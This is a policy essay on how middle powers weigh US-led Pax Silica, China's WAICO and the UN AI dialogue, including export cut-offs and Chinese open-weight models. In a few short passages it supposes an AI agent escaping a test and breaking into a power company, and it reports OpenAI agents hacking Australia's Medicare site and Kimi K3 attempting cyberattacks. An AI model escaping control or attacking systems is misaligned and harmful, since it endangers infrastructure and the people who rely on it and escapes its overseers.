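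But specialisation makes a country secure only if its partners keep supplying their part. In March 2026 the Carnegie Endowment contrasted Pax Silica's offer of access with the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era plan to control exports of AI technology, which the Trump administration had rescinded. It noted that the new offer came with no licensing requirements "yet". Three months later the order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 imposed a licensing requirement. It made no exception for Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore or India, all of which had joined Pax Silica by then. The order was still in force on 25 June, when 35 governments signed the Declaration on AI Opportunity.

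A State Department representative told The National that American dominance and the protection of critical technology were "not mutually exclusive", and that Pax Silica was "built exactly on that understanding". Helberg added that releasing the most advanced models carefully kept partners from being attacked. Washington still decides alone and its partners find out afterwards, even if Helberg is right and an ally agrees with a particular cut-off.

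The G7 discussed a "trusted partners" scheme eight days before the Pax Silica summit. This also suggests that membership of Pax Silica had not already secured that access for Britain and Japan, since they would otherwise have had little need for the scheme.

The San Francisco Declaration could make this worse. Its definition of sensitive technologies includes software whose misuse could pose significant risks to security, and a frontier model that can break into computer networks easily meets that definition. Members have therefore agreed that such models need protecting, but received no assurance that they will have access when Washington next restricts one.

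Membership does not give allies a seat in the most important safety talks either. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that while the United States was asking partners to guard their supply chains, it was working with China on ways to warn each other about AI safety problems and share methods of testing advanced systems. The emergency channel, which was not yet working in November, is between those two governments and excludes Britain, which has one of the world's best testing institutes.

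Governments can still reasonably join Pax Silica. The declarations are not binding, so a member can keep its AI rules and leave if the working groups start to demand changes. Members give up little by joining, and the benefits may grow if the promised projects go ahead. But it would be a mistake for a government to hold back its own AI rules to gain access that the declarations do not guarantee.

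Scott and Pan recommend that the United States give its allies better assurances that services will continue during a political crisis, and agree contingency plans with them. A promise of 30 days' notice before a cut-off, or of continued access for hospitals and power grids, would be worth more to most members than another declaration of shared purpose, but none of the three texts they have signed contains such a promise.

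## China's offer: the World AI Cooperation Organization and the UN route

A government that cannot get such a promise from Washington could turn to Beijing. Chinese companies publish models that anyone can download, and in July 2026 China founded the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai. China also backs the UN as a forum for AI governance, which the United States resists. None of the eight middle powers signed WAICO's agreement at the organization's founding, although Singapore was considering an invitation.

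### What WAICO is meant to do

Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO in July 2025. President Xi Jinping promoted it later that year at a summit of APEC, a group of Asia-Pacific economies, where the United States skipped the leaders' sessions (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, 2026). Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026. Its stated purpose is to promote cooperation and global governance so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment*, 2026).

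WAICO's planned work is mostly practical. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a grouping of post-Soviet communications authorities, lists three main functions: harmonising technical standards, making AI systems work together and supporting open-source software. The Russian business site Klerk.ru also lists joint research and education, and help with using AI in industry and medicine. Kazakhstan's draft, as summarised on Zakon.kz, limits all of this to civilian purposes. None of these functions gives WAICO power over companies that train models.

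Standards could still give China influence over how companies describe and check their models, even without a Chinese law that applied abroad. If dozens of governments asked for the same documents or tests when they bought AI, developers would start to supply them, and other buyers might accept them too.

Countries can join WAICO whatever their values or system of government, according to Developing Telecoms. The Council of Europe's AI convention commits its members to human rights and democracy. WAICO's policy lets in Belarus and Iran, but it also suits democracies such as Brazil and South Africa that dislike being judged by Western standards.

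These members' influence will depend on the voting rules and the budget, neither of which is covered in the Chinese ministry's announcement. WAICO had 38 members by November. China would need the support of 19 others if each member had one vote and decisions required a simple majority, but it might need only a few if votes were weighted by contributions. China already has the advantages of being the founder, the host and the depositary, the government that keeps the official text and records who has ratified it.

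WAICO has no results to judge yet. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Sina News (2026). Three days later, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said China was the first country to ratify it and was still working to get the organisation running (Yicai, 2026). Russia's acceptance took effect on 26 November.

### Who joined and who stayed away

The Asset's list of the first 29 signatories includes ten African countries and five members of ASEAN, the Southeast Asian group. Eight more countries signed at the end of July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Many other governments attended the conference that followed the signing, which drew official representatives from 102 countries and international organisations,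 according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026).

No G7 or EU country was among the 29, as an opinion piece in The Business Times points out. The table also shows some of the smaller forums each of the eight already shares with China.

| | WAICO | Smaller forums shared with China |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Did not sign in July | G20 |
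| France | Did not sign in July | G20 |
| Canada | Did not sign in July | G20, APEC |
| Japan | Did not sign in July | G20, APEC |
| South Korea | Did not sign in July | G20, APEC |
| Singapore | Invited, and considering it | APEC |
| India | Did not sign in July | G20, BRICS, Shanghai Cooperation Organization |
| European Union | No member state signed in July | G20 |

Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, told parliament that ASEAN had no common view on WAICO or the American-led Pax Silica, so Singapore would weigh the invitation to join WAICO alongside its other dealings with China and other AI initiatives. At least seven of ASEAN's eleven members have now signed the WAICO agreement, which gives Singapore a regional reason to join in addition to its relations with China.

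India's absence is more striking, because much of what WAICO promises resembles what India asked for at its own summit in New Delhi. Outlook Business' *China’s New AI Governance Body Explained* confirms that India stayed out. India also belongs to the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, a security and economic group, but was not among the nine countries behind its leaders' AI declaration, which Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization* reproduces. Rivalry with China is the most likely explanation, and Pakistan's place among WAICO's founders probably made India less willing to join.

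Making AI rules without Washington does not seem to draw countries toward Beijing. The EU, given its AI Act, and Canada, given its trade dispute with Washington, should be the first to move, yet neither is in WAICO. The countries that joined mostly want computing power, training and access to technology. Few of them were trying to regulate frontier models, although Brazil has many binding AI provisions.

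Even membership in WAICO is weak evidence that a government has chosen a side, because some members treat it as one more place to ask for support. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June 2026 and WAICO three weeks later. Kenya belongs to the network of testing institutes, and the leaders of Kenya and South Africa signed the Nordic call. Vietnam, Malaysia and Brunei are in the Pacific trade pact with Japan and Canada.

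### What governments wanted in Geneva

WAICO operates outside the UN, as Caixin Global (2026) notes, but China has been careful to present the two as compatible. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative Xi proposed in 2023, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Xinhua is China's state news agency, so it had an interest in quoting him.

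Ten days earlier, all 193 UN members had met in Geneva with companies, researchers and civil society groups for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The General Assembly had set up the Dialogue in August 2025 through resolution 79/325, which also created the UN scientific panel. Tanner and colleagues report that more than 1,500 written submissions came in beforehand. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building (help with skills, computing and public services) first. Most other groups put safety first.

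That ranking helps to explain WAICO's appeal. A ministry with no AI engineers gains little from a rule about how a Californian company tests its models, whereas China is offering to train engineers. Middle powers that bring only safety proposals to the UN are therefore asking most governments to support something those governments rank second.

The EU's representative, Roberto Viola, asked for a credible, independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. The United States sent a lower-level representative, Katie Strickland, an adviser in the White House science office, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. Washington is evidently willing to attend UN discussions as long as they have no authority over AI.

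The meeting's main proposal was a "Dialogue of Dialogues", which would link existing initiatives without creating a regulator. Costa Rica suggested starting with "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027. Chatham House lists what this could include:

- shared terms and comparable risk categories
- consistent documentation
- incident reports that different countries' systems can exchange
- tests that work in several languages

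A developer in Nairobi could then test a model once and use the results in Brussels and Brasília, which would save a small company a good deal of money. Governments can agree on arrangements like this without the consent of the United States or China. Chatham House accepts that the UN process cannot bind either country, or compete with Pax Silica or WAICO.

At a private discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise, more than one participant saw the Geneva meeting as the first real chance for poorer countries to influence AI governance worldwide, while others found it too abstract. The Dialogue may be short-lived. Its mandate covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027, and Chatham House worries that the next Secretary-General could neglect it. WAICO, by contrast, has a permanent home and a host with money. Middle powers that want a worldwide forum outside Chinese control should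 probably make sure that the General Assembly extends the Dialogue. The United States could vote against an extension, but it lost heavily in the vote on the scientific panel's members.

### Agreeing with China at the UN

China is easier to work with at the UN than the United States, but that does not mean it has accepted oversight of its developers. The scientific panel can only assess published research, and the Dialogue can only host discussions. A draft of the resolution, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), also limits both to non-military AI. Beijing gives up little by supporting bodies like these. China did not sign the Nordic call, which asked for independent testing, and it endorsed the American-written Carolina Principles.

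Votes can be misleading in the same way. Neither China nor any of the seven middle-power countries opposed the scientific panel's members. But almost every country that voted took the same side, so these countries would have done so even if China had never spoken to them.

A middle power would show alignment more clearly by making a sacrifice that suited Beijing, such as dropping a restriction on Chinese equipment, adopting a Chinese standard that its own companies disliked, or withdrawing from work with American testers. Joining WAICO might lead to such a change, but a government could also join and then ignore most of what the organization produced. Britain's absence from the Nordic call is closer to alignment with Washington than anything the eight have done in AI governance is to alignment with China.

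In July, Xi warned against stretching the idea of national security too far in AI, which The Business Times reads as a rebuke to American policy. After the June cut-off, many of Washington's allies would have agreed with that warning, but they still did not join the World AI Cooperation Organization.

### The pull of Chinese models

China's technology may be the stronger attraction. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) reported in August that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 ranked third on the Vals Index of AI models, behind two Anthropic models. Kimi K3 is much cheaper to run than the leading American models, and users can download and modify it. Chatham House argues that these advantages support China's diplomacy and its attempt to write the rules for AI.

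By Sebastian Raschka's calculation in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the best downloadable model on 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed ones. The best American downloadable model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. A government that wants a model on its own servers but not a Chinese one therefore gives up about three months. If the length of software tasks that models can complete doubles every four to seven months, as in the study that the UN panel cited, the Chinese model could handle tasks longer by a factor of:

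2^(3/7) ≈ 1.3 at the slower rate

2^(3/4) ≈ 1.7 at the faster rate

This hardly matters to a tax office that wants to summarise letters, but it matters more to a software company whose competitors use the better model.

The risks of using a Chinese model depend on how a country uses it. If people use the developer's own app, their questions go to a company under Chinese law, and that company can change or close the service. In February 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app in South Korea after the privacy regulator raised concerns about personal data, and resumed them about two months later. Running the published weights on local servers avoids these problems. India's technology minister said in January 2025 that the country would host DeepSeek's models itself. In November 2025 AI Singapore, a national research programme, released a model for Southeast Asian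 languages built on Alibaba's Qwen. These early cases show governments separating the model from the company's service, but they do not show how widely the eight use Chinese models now.

Local hosting also gives the supplier's government less power over foreign users. Washington could have Fable 5 switched off because Anthropic ran it, but nobody in Beijing can switch off a copy of Kimi K3 in a data centre in Busan. Foreign users would still lose out if China told its companies to stop publishing weights, but they would keep the models they had and have months to find replacements as those models slowly went out of date. A downloaded model may still have political biases or hidden flaws that its users don't find.

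WAICO adds little to the appeal of China's open models, because governments that stay out can use the published weights too. Singapore, for example, does not need to join to build on Qwen. To give members something extra, China would have to offer them computing power, training or money that it withholds from others.

The bigger risk for a middle power may be Washington's reaction. Suspicion about SK Telecom's alleged Chinese ties may already have contributed to the June cut-off, so a country that uses Chinese models could lose some access to American AI even if it never moved closer to Beijing politically.

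### If Washington and Beijing settle matters themselves

While middle powers worried about having to choose between the United States and China, the two countries began talking to each other. After promising more safety talks, they announced an AI dialogue on 26 September 2026. The Business Times takes this as a sign that both want practical guardrails for their technological rivalry. The two governments plan to share testing methods and to warn each other about AI incidents through a channel, which VOA reported was not yet working in mid-November.

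Such a channel would be useful to everyone. If an AI agent escaped from a test in Hangzhou and broke into an American power company, officials in Washington might take it for a deliberate attack, and a quick message from Beijing could prevent a crisis. Other countries would benefit without contributing anything, much as in the benevolent version of hegemonic stability theory, but with two hegemons. The two countries have most of the world's AI computing power, so any limits they agreed on would cover far more frontier training than a treaty among the eight could.

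But neither the United States nor China would have to warn other countries. When OpenAI's agents hacked Australia's Medicare website and overran a German wiki, a U.S. warning to China would not have helped Australia or Germany. The U.S. and Chinese governments might even agree to keep an incident quiet, because publicity would embarrass one of them and give the other little advantage.

If Washington and Beijing agreed on their own way to measure a dangerous ability, most developers would have to follow it. The network of testing institutes would then have to either adopt a method it had no part in choosing or use one that the largest developers ignored.

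Middle powers could still exchange incident reports among themselves, as the Nordic call proposes, and ask for copies of any American or Chinese warning that concerns their territory. Britain and Canada might receive some warnings through the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, but Singapore, India and the EU would need another arrangement.

### Should middle powers include China?

An agreement that left out both the United States and China would cover no frontier developer. Including China would at least bring in the companies that make the best open models. Those companies matter especially because nobody can recall a model once its weights are public, and only the developer can test it and add safeguards before release. The safeguards on Kimi K3 did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks.

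China already has some contact with other countries on AI safety. Chinese officials attended the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where the Chinese company Zhipu AI signed voluntary safety commitments, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* China was not among the ten founding members of the testing network later that year, although a growing number of Chinese institutions do similar work. In July 2026, a Chinese state research academy invited organisations everywhere to pool their methods for evaluating models at a UN summit in Geneva. In Singapore, Chinese and American researchers have also agreed on research priorities.

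The main argument against including China is that the United States might punish the other members for it. The US government has already interrupted AISI's access to American models once, when China was not involved, and giving China a seat in the network would give it a much stronger reason to do so again.

Some of the information is also dangerous to share with any rival. A test that shows how to get past a model's safeguards can help an attacker as much as a defender, and Chinese and Western governments hack each other's networks. Vetoes are another risk. If a group decides by consensus, adding another powerful member with its own developers to protect will probably weaken the text.

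These objections are strongest for testing and much weaker for science, where Chinese experts already take part and the reports use published research. Incident reporting is in between. Governments could agree with China on what counts as a serious incident and which facts a report should contain, while sharing the technical details of unfixed flaws only with a smaller group. The testing network could likewise invite Chinese experts to discuss how to run a fair test but keep them out of sessions on unreleased American models. Washington might object even to that, although it has been planning its own talks with Beijing on testing methods.
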